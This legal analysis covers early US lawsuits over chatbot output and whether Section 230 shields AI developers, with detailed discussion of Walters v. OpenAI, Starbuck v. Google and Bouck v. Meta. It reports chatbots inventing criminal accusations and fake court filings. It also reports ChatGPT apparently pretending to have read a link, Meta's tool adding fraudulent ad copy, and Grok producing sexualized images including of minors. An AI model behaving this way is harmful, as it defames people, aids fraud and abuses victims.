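# Early lawsuits over what AI chatbots say: defamation, product liability and the missing Section 230 defense

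## What Section 230 protects, and how a lawsuit over AI output proceeds

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini compose their answers piece by piece from patterns in text, and they sometimes state false things as fact, which is called hallucination. Since 2023, people in the United States have sued AI developers because a chatbot falsely accused them of crimes, or because they or their children came to harm after talking with one. Internet companies sued over words on their services have usually first invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law under which a service is not liable for what other people post. In the best-known chatbot cases, the developer did not base its defense on that law.

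Congress wrote Section 230 largely to undo *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York state court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a libelous message on one of its financial boards. The court reasoned that Prodigy had made itself a publisher, like a newspaper, by deleting some messages as offensive or in bad taste. CompuServe, which had no chance to review what went up, had won a similar case four years earlier. Prodigy carried more than 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all, so the safe course after the ruling was to remove nothing. Congress wanted services to be able to take down some posts without becoming liable for the rest. This history comes from *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), a leading opinion on the statute from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the West. The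 judges added that Congress meant to protect the removal of users' content, "not the creation of content", a distinction that matters a good deal for AI.

### The wording of the shield

Section 230's protection comes from a single sentence, subsection (c)(1), which bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". Courts in the Ninth Circuit divide this into three conditions, as a Ninth Circuit panel did again in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), and a defendant must meet all three.

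"Interactive computer service" is the easy requirement to meet. The definitions in *47 USCS § 230* cover any system that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". Forums and search engines fit, and a chatbot that runs on its developer's machines and answers the public seems to fit as well.

Whether a claim treats the defendant as a "publisher or speaker" depends on the duty that the plaintiff says the defendant broke. If the defendant could perform that duty only by monitoring what other people post, the claim treats it as a publisher. In *Doe*, a woman who sued Meta over sex trafficking on Instagram argued, among other things, that Meta should have verified the age and identity of people opening accounts. The panel held that Section 230 barred this claim because such checks are part of deciding whose content to publish. She also argued that Meta should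 have offered a better tool for reporting traffickers. Section 230 didn't bar that claim, because Meta could improve the tool without necessarily monitoring anyone's posts.

Most of the difficulty with chatbots comes from the remaining phrase, "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online, so a piece of content can have several providers. A service that is one of them is not protected for that content, even if a user did most of the work. Courts consider each piece of content separately, so a website can be protected for one paragraph on a page but not for the next.

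Section 230 gives no protection in some areas of law, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and certain sex-trafficking claims. But as a federal statute it overrides any state law inconsistent with it, and defamation and product liability are mostly state law, so it could matter a great deal to these suits.

### When a service has "developed" content

The *Roommates* court had to define "development" narrowly. In a loose sense, a search engine develops content whenever it sorts a list, and if that were enough to lose Section 230's protection, no protection would be left.

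Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one, and had about 150,000 active listings. To sign up, a subscriber had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and had to pick preferences about roommates on the same points from menus that the company had written. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The court divided the site into parts:

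- The company had written the questions itself, so it had no shield for asking them.
- It had none for the resulting profiles either, or for the search and email systems that hid listings from people on the basis of their answers. Subscribers supplied the answers, but the company required them and limited the choices, which made it a developer "at least in part".
- It kept the shield for an open box headed "Additional Comments", where some subscribers wrote plainly discriminatory things. The company had not asked for those.

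These results follow from the material contribution test. A service counts as developing content, and so loses the shield, when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Merely adding to the content isn't enough. In the court's examples, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's post keeps the shield even if the post is libelous, but an editor who deletes the word "not" from a message that somebody "did not steal the artwork" loses the shield because the edit creates the libel. A search engine that answers a query for a "white roommate" keeps the shield because it has only provided a neutral tool.

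Three of the eleven judges dissented from the central part of this. They thought the majority had rewritten the definition of a content provider and left websites with "no bright lines", and the line has been hard to draw ever since. The majority answered that close cases should be resolved in the website's favor. It did not decide whether Roommates.com had broken any housing law, and sent that question back to the trial court. Even when Section 230 does not protect a defendant, the plaintiff still has to prove the claim.

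### One accusation, three services

Suppose somebody falsely writes on a local forum that a dentist stole money from a charity. Under Section 230, the dentist can sue the writer, who provided the information, but not the forum, which is a service displaying another person's words. The forum is protected even if it deletes other posts or trims long ones, which is the situation Congress passed the law to address.

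Next, a search engine indexes the forum and shows the accusation in its results, either quoted or as a snippet. The writer still provided the accusation. The search engine has made the lie easier to find, perhaps much easier, but has done nothing to make it false.

Even without the forum post, a chatbot might tell a patient who asks about the dentist that she stole from a charity, though nobody had ever written this. The shield applies only if somebody other than the developer provided the accusation, and it is hard to say who. The patient typed the question but made no accusation. *Roommates* also weakens any argument that the user set the process going. The site in that case had pointed out that subscribers took the last step before publication, and the court replied that a projectionist who presses the last button has not produced the movie. The people whose writing was used to train the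 model supplied the raw material, in some sense, but they did not write the sentence about the dentist either. The Ninth Circuit also warned that a shield for every use of data first obtained from third parties would eliminate the exception for developers.

Plenty of output falls between quoting and inventing. A chatbot with web access may repeat the forum post word for word, in which case it looks much like the search engine. Or a user may type in the accusation and ask for a more persuasive version. *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over scam advertisements that Meta's AI tools allegedly helped to write, raised a similar problem. In reasoning reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the federal judge followed the definition closely and said that if Meta was sufficiently involved in creating or developing the ads, both Meta and the scammers had provided them.

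### From complaint to appeal

A plaintiff opens a civil suit with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims based on them. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that even if the allegations are true, the law entitles the plaintiff to nothing. The judge therefore takes the factual allegations as true and weighs no evidence. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a defamation suit over Google's AI tools, the judge retold the complaint at length while conveying "no agreement with the truth of the matters asserted". Delaware judges let a suit continue if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", a lower standard than the plausibility that federal judges require.

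Discovery follows, in which each side hands over documents and questions the other's witnesses under oath. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, in which the judge rules on the evidence without a trial because no material fact is in real dispute. That ruling can end the case. If real disputes remain, a jury or judge settles them at trial. The loser can then appeal, and appeals judges mostly review questions of law.

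*Walters v. OpenAI* took almost two years and ended without reaching a jury. The radio host Mark Walters sued in June 2023, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). According to a party's filing in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), OpenAI moved the case to federal court, filed two motions to dismiss there, and filed a third after the federal court sent the case back to state court in Georgia. The Georgia judge denied the third motion in January 2024. The short order in the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* gives no reasons, so it doesn't show what the judge thought of any particular defense. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that OpenAI won at summary judgment on May 19, 2025.

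That timetable explains why Section 230 is most valuable at the start of a lawsuit. A service that wins on a motion to dismiss has paid for a round of briefs, but if it wins the same point only after discovery, it has paid for everything in between. A small forum might delete a post rather than risk that expense. The *Roommates* majority had this in mind when it wanted close cases resolved in favor of websites, to spare them "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), called the quick exit from bogus cases the law's "true benefit". Brannon and Holmes (2024) write in *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service overview, that the First Amendment would stop some suits over hosted speech even without the statute, but probably fewer.

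Masnick was writing two days after a ruling that angered him. In the Ninth Circuit case *California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a trial judge had barred some claims about Facebook and Instagram under Section 230 but not others, and Meta wanted to appeal its losses immediately. Appeals normally wait for the final judgment because, as the privacy group EPIC explained, parties could otherwise drag out a case by appealing every decision. A narrow exception covers defendants whom the law protects from being in court at all, such as officials with certain immunities. The panel held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, so the exception does not apply and an appeals court can review a denial of the defense after the case is over. The panel conceded that earlier opinions had used the word "immunity" loosely.

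Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation that services far poorer than Meta will now have to pay for suits that Section 230 ultimately rules out. That will happen when a trial judge wrongly denies a motion to dismiss. But services can still file that motion, and those that win it still leave the case early, so Masnick's headline overstates the damage. The cost falls on defendants who raise Section 230 and lose, and chatbot developers have more reason than most to expect that outcome because their argument is weaker than a forum's.

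Most of the rulings on chatbots so far come from trial judges, whose decisions don't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. Appeals courts can make binding law, but only for the courts beneath them. A published Ninth Circuit opinion on Section 230 binds federal trial judges in California, but judges in Georgia or Delaware can choose whether to follow it. The panel in *Doe* marked its own decision as not precedent. A ruling that isn't binding can still persuade other judges. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) quotes a judge who dismissed two suits much like *Bouck* in July 2026. The judge wrote, "I agree with Judge Seeborg", referring to the colleague who had dismissed *Bouck* the month before.

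In *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit repeated the rule that cases set no precedent "for propositions not considered". So if a developer never raises Section 230 and the judge never discusses it, the ruling sets no precedent on whether the law covers chatbots.

### Two families of claims, four cases

A person may sue for defamation when a chatbot makes a false statement about them to someone else. In Delaware, the plaintiff must show that the statement was defamatory, that it was published to a third party, that it referred to the plaintiff, that the third party understood it as defamatory, and that the plaintiff was injured. Publication means only that at least one other person received the statement, so a private chat can be enough. A public figure must also prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Defamation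 claims inherently treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, so whether Section 230 applies to a chatbot's output depends on who provided the words.

Product liability and negligence suits come from users who were hurt, or from their families. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that a defect, for instance in the design or the warnings, caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Negligence requires proof that the developer failed to take reasonable care. These plaintiffs have a second argument against Section 230 protection, that the developer broke a manufacturer's duty rather than a publisher's. This worked in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where the Ninth Circuit let a claim proceed because the duty not to design an app that encourages dangerous driving had nothing to do with monitoring posts. The argument mostly failed in *Doe*, where the dangers came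 from other users.

The four main cases, as they stood in December 2026:

- *Walters v. OpenAI*, Gwinnett County Superior Court, Georgia, filed 2023. Defamation. The court granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025.
- *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal district court in Florida, filed 2024. Product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in May 2025, and the parties reported a settlement in January 2026.
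- *Bouck v. Meta*, federal district court in California, filed 2025. Aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and other claims by people who lost money to scam ads. As Goldman recounts, the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defense on a motion to dismiss in March 2026, then dismissed the suit in June under federal securities law.
- *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware Superior Court, filed October 2025. Defamation. The judge denied Google's motion to dismiss in July 2026.

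## Where Section 230 was raised, and what courts said

*Bouck* is the only one of the four main cases in which a court ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI output. The developers' main filings suggest why the judges in the other three never reached the question.

### Three cases without the defense

OpenAI won *Walters* with a brief that contains no Section 230 argument. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the company argued that the output was not defamatory, that Walters could not prove actual malice, and that he had no damages to recover. The only statutes in the brief's table of authorities are three sections of the Georgia code. OpenAI's earlier motion to dismiss seems to have left out Section 230 as well. Ballard Spahr summarized it as arguing that the user who received the false statement knew it was false, and that ChatGPT's terms of use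 warned of errors. OpenAI also filed an answer listing affirmative defenses, which defendants use to preserve points they may never argue. Even if Section 230 was on that list, OpenAI did not argue it when it sought summary judgment.

Section 230 does not appear anywhere in the 49-page decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, although some secondary accounts report that the judge rejected a Section 230 defense. The defendants relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the argument that the Character.AI app is not a product. The confusion may come from a passage where the judge quoted an earlier case about the dating app Grindr, in which the plaintiff sued over the app's design and not over other users' messages. Plaintiffs often use that distinction to get around Section 230, but the judge in *Garcia* used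 it to decide what counts as a product.

Pete Furlong, who leads policy research at the Center for Humane Technology and helped with the *Garcia* suit, has also said of Character.AI that "they have not claimed Section 230 as a defense". He called this a kind of recognition that the defense is probably not valid for chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*). Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck* did not rest on Section 230 either, and the Delaware ruling is about defamation law.

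But developers have not given up the defense. In November 2025, a month after Furlong's remarks appeared, OpenAI argued in a court filing that Section 230 barred the Raine family's claims that ChatGPT was to blame for a teenager's suicide, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. So Furlong, who was on the plaintiff's side in *Garcia*, probably read too much into one company not raising the defense.

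### Bouck v. Meta

The plaintiffs in *Bouck* lost money on shares of China Liberal Education Holdings in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and sell their own shares while the victims are buying. Ads on Facebook and Instagram led people to WhatsApp groups, where the scammers persuaded them to buy. Meta owns all three services. One ad showed Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America, apparently offering free stock tips.

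Chief Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on Meta's first motion to dismiss on March 24, 2026. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, published by The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the order at length. The plaintiffs pointed to three tools that Meta gives advertisers. Flexible Format picks the images, layout and placement that Meta predicts will perform best. Dynamic Creative combines images, text and other parts of an ad in different ways. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to produce new text and images. The complaint alleged that the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the ads featuring Subramanian.

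As the judge described it, the process with Advantage+ Creative runs like this:

1. A scammer enters a message, for instance a promise of enormous weekly returns.
2. The tool generates many ads. Some contain the scammer's own wording, and others add new language, images or video chosen to make the message more effective.
3. Meta shows the ads to users, some of whom click through to the WhatsApp group.

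The second step decided the motion. A Reuters journalist had asked the tool for an ad about whether people were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". It produced ads with that line, but also ads with an invitation the journalist had not written, to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". The judge accepted that the tool would never have produced such language without a scammer's "inspiration", but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

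This fits the material contribution test fairly well. The ads were unlawful because they made false statements, and Meta's software had allegedly written some of them. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers alone had provided the offending content. That would be a good argument for a tool that only resizes a picture, but a tool that adds a false claim about a "proven system" is closer to the editor in *Roommates* who creates a libel by deleting the word "not".

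The judge also relied on *Forrest v. Meta*, a 2024 decision from the same federal district. A prominent businessman had sued over ads in which scammers impersonated him to sell sham cryptocurrency investments. The court found a factual dispute about Meta's role, because he alleged that Meta's systems determined the finished ads' appearance and adjusted them to attract more interaction. Judge Seeborg read *Forrest* as holding that optimizing an ad's appearance could be enough to lose Section 230 protection, and thought the *Bouck* plaintiffs had a stronger case because they alleged that Meta had generated text. *Forrest* is the weaker of the two grounds, because a better layout makes a fraudulent ad more persuasive but doesn't make a true statement false.

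The judge in *Bouck* ruled on allegations, holding only that it was plausible that Meta had created some of the fraudulent statements. The Reuters ads were an experiment, and nobody had yet shown which lines in the actual stock ads came from the tool and which from the scammers. Goldman suggests one broader reading of the order, that Section 230 does not cover text a model creates but may cover text it copies word for word from a user or an index. No appeals court has reviewed the decision.

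Even without Section 230 protection, the plaintiffs still had to show that Meta actually knew of the fraud to hold it liable for aiding and abetting. The judge thought a jury could infer this because the ads were "facially ridiculous" and had passed Meta's review. Meta objected that the review was largely automated, and the judge replied that Meta had chosen to automate it. He also thought Meta might have learned of the fraud as soon as a scammer typed the request into Advantage+ Creative. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet objected in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* that this reasoning penalizes a company for having automated review rather than none. Her criticism seems right, because a company does not obviously know what a sentence means just because its program processed it. A similar difficulty arises in defamation suits where a public figure must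 prove what the developer knew.

### The same judge, the same day

Judge Seeborg decided *Suddeth v. Meta* on March 24 as well, but Meta won that case. The suit also concerned ads for Chinese stock scams. The scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to fake their endorsements, and the plaintiffs argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. In the passages that Goldman quotes, the judge called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He reasoned that the scammers alone had chosen the likenesses and the lies, and that Meta's tools for spreading the ads were neutral as to content. He distinguished *Bouck* because Meta had allegedly been a "genuine co-conspirator in the creation of the offending content" in that case.

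The two results therefore depended on what the plaintiffs alleged Meta's software had done. Section 230 depends on who provided the content, and amplifying content doesn't change who provided it, even though distribution can do more harm than drafting. A badly written lie shown to ten million people may well hurt more victims than a polished one shown to a thousand.

### How the winning argument lost the case

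The *Bouck* plaintiffs' victory lasted less than three months. Meta filed a second motion to dismiss, this time under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA), which bars certain state-law securities fraud suits from both state and federal courts. Meta relied on the plaintiffs' successful theory that it had helped to create the ads. If that was true, Meta argued, the suit was about false statements by Meta that led people to buy securities, and SLUSA bars such suits.

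The plaintiffs answered that the ads had drawn them into the WhatsApp groups but had not been material to their decision to buy the stock. On June 11, 2026, the judge held that SLUSA applied if the false statements mattered to the purchases, and that the claims failed on the merits if they didn't. Goldman calls this a familiar "switcheroo" in the Ninth Circuit, where plaintiffs avoid Section 230 with an argument that then defeats the rest of their case. The plaintiffs could in theory sue under federal securities law instead, but he doubts they will because the requirements for such a complaint are demanding.

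SLUSA does not bar a defamation claim by someone whom a chatbot has falsely called an embezzler. Showing that the developer's system composed the accusation defeats the Section 230 defense and helps prove that plaintiff's claim. Product liability plaintiffs have a harder time, because the more they stress that the developer wrote the harmful words, the more their suit looks like a complaint about words, which courts generally do not treat as products.

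### Who else could have provided the words

A developer seeking Section 230 protection could argue that the user or the writers of the training text provided the content, and that its model is a neutral tool that processes whatever comes in. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer whom Nolan interviewed, noted that some courts have excused companies whose algorithms are "content neutral", meaning that they sort or match users' material without altering it. A developer could try to extend those rulings to a model that treats every prompt the same way. Walke thinks this argument fails under the statute's wording, because the platform's own code generates the content.

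The prompt is the better candidate for content provided by someone else. In *Walters*, the user first pasted in passages from a real legal complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately, according to OpenAI. Had those passages been libelous, OpenAI could have made a fairly strong argument that the user provided the libel. But ChatGPT produced the accusation against Walters in a later conversation, after the user had supplied only a link to the complaint, and neither the link nor the complaint accused him of anything. *Bouck* weighs against Section 230 protection for the developer even when the user asked for something fraudulent, at least for the wording that the tool added.

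Law professor Eugene Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* (2023) argues that a libel plaintiff in such a case is complaining that the program composed a new libel, not that it repeated someone else's from its training text. Human authors also build their sentences from words they first read elsewhere, and nobody treats the earlier writers as the source of what they say. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of the House, told The Washington Post in 2023 that the law would be no defense when ChatGPT itself creates the unlawful content. Courts don't have to follow a legislator's later opinion of his own statute, but Cox's opinion matches the text.

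Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School told Nolan that she expects Section 230 protection to often still apply where AI is "extractive", pulling quotes or snippets from sources as a search engine does, but to be much weaker where a chatbot generates new text for a particular user. Many products now do both in a single answer, so a judge might have to consider each sentence separately.

### Why a developer might leave it out

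The filings in *Walters* and the order in *Garcia* don't explain why the developers didn't raise Section 230, so any explanation is inference. The simplest is that they expected the defense to fail. A ruling against them would have given other plaintiffs an opinion to cite, and OpenAI had three other grounds in *Walters*, any of which would have been enough to win.

The defense is also awkward for a company that sells generated text, because it would have to tell the court that somebody else provided the words. In its *Walters* brief, OpenAI quoted its own expert as saying that the core benefits of a language model include "generating never-before-seen content in seconds", which is hard to reconcile with that claim. OpenAI also argued in the brief that the outcome would be no different for "a newspaper, book, or blog", and a newspaper has no Section 230 protection for its own articles.

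The defendants in *Garcia* relied on listeners' rights, meaning the interest of Character.AI's users in receiving the output. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that this let them avoid taking a position on whether they were publishing anything, which could help them deny being publishers in a later defamation suit. A Section 230 defense would have raised the question of authorship again. But lawyers may plead conflicting arguments, and OpenAI's filing against the Raine family shows that they sometimes do.

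### Losing the defense in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* on August 10, 2026 that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. As a result, a developer that loses a Section 230 argument in a federal trial court in California must usually wait until the case ends to appeal.

Meta's best textual argument relied on a sentence about inconsistent state laws, which says "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed". Meta argued that because the second half already rules out liability, the first half must rule out being sued at all. The panel read the sentence as a rule about federal law overriding state law. The two halves might cover different remedies, or Congress might have repeated itself to be safe. The sentence was not in the original House version. It was added among what a congressional report called "minor modifications",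 an unlikely place to create a right not to be sued. The judges also pointed to statutes that expressly grant immunity from suit. They noted that the Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have directly addressed the issue, reached the same conclusion in 2016.

Another part of the panel's reasoning matters more for AI. An order qualifies for this kind of immediate appeal only if the issue is completely separate from the merits. The panel held that Section 230 isn't separate, because a court has to examine what each claim is about. The two plainly overlap when a claim concerns generated text. In *Bouck*, the defense and much of the fraud claim both depended on which words the tool had written.

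A defendant can still seek an early appeal by asking the trial judge for permission. Meta had tried this earlier in the same litigation, and the judge refused. The case concerned social media features, not a chatbot, and the panel did not decide whether Section 230 barred any of the claims.

### The Grok image suits

The next rulings could come from suits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a photograph, and Grok would reply publicly with the result. According to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs in a proposed class action say that people used instructions such as "Remove her clothes", and that from about December 2025 Grok produced hundreds of thousands of sexualized images, some showing minors. On January 8, 2026, xAI limited the feature again.

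These facts are better for a Section 230 defense than an invented crime would be. The user picks the photograph and asks for what makes the image unlawful, so xAI could compare Grok to photo-editing software. But Grok, not the user, supplies the nude image. Judge Seeborg's reasoning about inspiration and creation would seem to apply directly, though other judges are free to reject it. Ashley St. Clair, who sued xAI in New York over sexualized images of herself, argues in her complaint that material Grok generates and publishes "is xAI's own creation", according to The Verge. Three teenagers from Tennessee have filed a suit in California that could also test the limits of the law (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

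Reports on these suits up to early September 2026 describe no ruling on Section 230, and the parties spent the summer on preliminary disputes. In San José, xAI wanted the class action moved to Texas and paused during related criminal proceedings, and on July 30 the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026). A federal judge in New York refused to halt the transfer of another Grok suit to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). xAI has also sued to challenge a Minnesota law against "nudification". Gizmodo reported that on September 4 the judge declined to suspend the law because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and that he left the constitutional questions for later.

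## Defamation suits over invented facts: Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google

Neither OpenAI nor Google based its main motion on Section 230, so both judges applied the ordinary elements of defamation: a defamatory meaning, publication, fault and damages. Judge Tracie Cason in Georgia decided *Walters* after discovery and found that Mark Walters had failed on meaning, fault and damages. Judge Adams in Delaware had only Robby Starbuck's allegations to consider and let his suit continue. The different stages of the two cases explain much of the difference in outcome, but the facts and the states' laws also differ.

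### The false statements

Frederick Riehl edits AmmoLand.com, a gun-rights news site. In May 2023 he also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, and he had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. On May 3 SAF sued the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl already had a press release about the suit and a copy of the complaint, but he wanted ChatGPT to summarize it. Pasting in passages had worked, so he opened a new conversation and gave only a link. OpenAI described what followed in its summary judgment brief:

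1. ChatGPT's first reply was that it had no internet access and could not read documents.
2. Riehl entered the same link again with no other text. This time ChatGPT produced a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer.
3. He asked once more whether it could read the link, and the new summary named the treasurer as Mark Walters.
4. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT generated one.

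Walters has never been SAF's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT then generated the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*. Riehl looked up the case number and found that it belonged to an unrelated suit. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF, who told him the whole thing was made up. All this took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never published the accusation. The next day, he and Walters both entered the same prompts, but ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation.

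Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist from Tennessee, sued over 22 outputs that he says Google's AI tools produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. The Delaware Superior Court's list of the outputs includes false claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Four outputs placed him at the Capitol riot on January 6, 2021. He alleges that the tools also invented sources for their claims. Google does not contend that any of the outputs are true.

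### Would a reader take it as fact?

Judge Cason gave no reasons when she refused to dismiss *Walters*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* notes that this is not unusual for a state court. Her summary judgment order does give reasons. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way, and that this alone was enough to decide the case.

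The words "in Riehl's position" matter because Riehl had several reasons to doubt ChatGPT's output. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, and later gave a knowledge cutoff date before SAF filed its suit. Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, adds that the judge cited expert testimony blaming the error partly on Riehl's prompting and his choice to ignore the warnings. Riehl had also received "flat-out fictional" answers from ChatGPT before, and he had the real complaint in front of him.

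Riehl's own belief is harder to establish, and the two sides quoted the same deposition to support opposite accounts of it. According to OpenAI, he saw immediately that the summary was wrong and knew that Walters had no role in SAF's finances. Walters quoted him calling the output "very convincing" and saying "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also testified that he hadn't believed the message about internet access, because ChatGPT went on to produce convincing statements to the contrary. OpenAI's brief, filed before Walters's, had acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl at one point suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit in non-public files, but argued that no reasonable user would have thought so.

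Judge Cason concluded that Riehl did not believe the output. That looks like the weaker part of her reasoning, because at summary judgment a judge is supposed to view disputed facts in favor of the side opposing the motion. Her finding about the reasonable reader is stronger, but she wrote, oddly, that such a user would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". People check an accusation because they think it might be true, and most of them can't call the supposed plaintiff to ask.

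Riehl's doubts would have mattered less in Delaware. Google tried to rely on *Walters*, but Judge Adams noted that Delaware law doesn't require the recipient to have believed the statement. It is enough that a third party would understand it as defamatory. She did not decide whether a chatbot's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can, and Google can still argue otherwise later.

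### How far a disclaimer goes

OpenAI's warnings helped it on nearly every issue in *Walters*. A line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the terms of use advised people to check the output. After discovery, OpenAI could prove the warnings' wording and placement, and that Riehl had seen them.

Google had none of that evidence before the court in *Starbuck*. The complaint did not mention a disclaimer, so Google asked Judge Adams to take judicial notice of its warnings, that is, to accept them as fact without formal proof. She refused. Nothing before her showed what warnings, if any, had appeared to the people who read about Starbuck, or how prominent they were. Google can raise the point again once it has evidence in the record.

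The law professor Eric Goldman wrote on his blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat liability, "this litigation genre is moot". Developers can put a warning under every answer at almost no cost.

Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins each story by admitting it may not be true. He also cited a Georgia case, *Smith v. Stewart*, which held that labeling a book fiction does not protect the writer if readers could still take it as describing real events. Both points have some force. Readers who see a general warning know that some answers are wrong but not which ones, and a person who asks a chatbot about a contractor presumably expects most of the answer to be right. The order is easier to defend if it covers only readers who, like Riehl, have strong separate reasons for doubt. Goldman thinks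 the case was too weak to be much of a guide to stronger ones.

A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) defends a broader reading. It argues that when a journalist copies a chatbot's libel into a newspaper article, it's sound policy for the victim to have better odds against the newspaper than against the developer. Developers then have a reason to warn users and to invest in reducing errors. This works tolerably well for falsehoods that reach print, but a business has no newspaper to sue if a customer reads a false AI answer and quietly goes elsewhere.

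### Who received the statement

The accusation reaching Riehl alone should have been enough for publication, but OpenAI disputed this in a footnote. It cited *Murray v. ILG Technologies*, a 2019 federal decision under Georgia law that erroneous software output was not a publication. If courts extended that decision to chatbots, it would end most such suits in Georgia regardless of what readers believed. According to the law firm Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Judge Cason's order rests on other grounds. Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025) reports that the claim failed on publication because Riehl never spread the accusation. That seems to be a mistake, since a libel can count as published even if the recipient never repeats it.

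Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received any of the 22 outputs. His complaint referred to his children and colleagues, and to two people who approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had been at the Capitol. He also relied on an output from Google's AI that gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false statements about him.

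Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the AI about the size of its audience but not about the crimes it attributed to him. This is a good objection to using the number as evidence, but on a motion to dismiss, Judge Adams had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favor. She thought it possible that the system tracked its users, had counted correctly, and had not been manipulated into giving that answer. She inferred that at least some of the 2.8 million people had received the outputs he was suing over.

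The inference is weak because nothing in the opinion shows that the chatbot could consult records of other people's conversations, and a model that invents criminal convictions can also invent a seven-digit number. Discovery into Google's records may settle the question. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two people who approached him would have to be named and questioned, and called this "probably our problem at that stage".

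### Negligence

In Georgia, even a defamation plaintiff who isn't a public figure must prove at least negligence. The standard is what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience normal in its profession would do, and plaintiffs usually prove that standard through an expert. OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, testified that every major language model available to the public could hallucinate and that OpenAI led the industry in reducing the problem. Walters offered no expert and did not rebut White's testimony.

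Walters's lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Judge Cason answered that publishers are not negligent merely because they know they can make mistakes. Walters's rule would impose strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every false output no matter how careful it had been.

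She was probably right about that argument, but Walters could have made a narrower one. ChatGPT first replied, correctly, that it could not open the link. When Riehl entered the same link again, it produced a summary as if it had read the document. An expert might have testified about whether a careful developer in 2023 would have caught this failure and what it would have cost to fix. Without such evidence, the judge found that OpenAI had exercised reasonable care.

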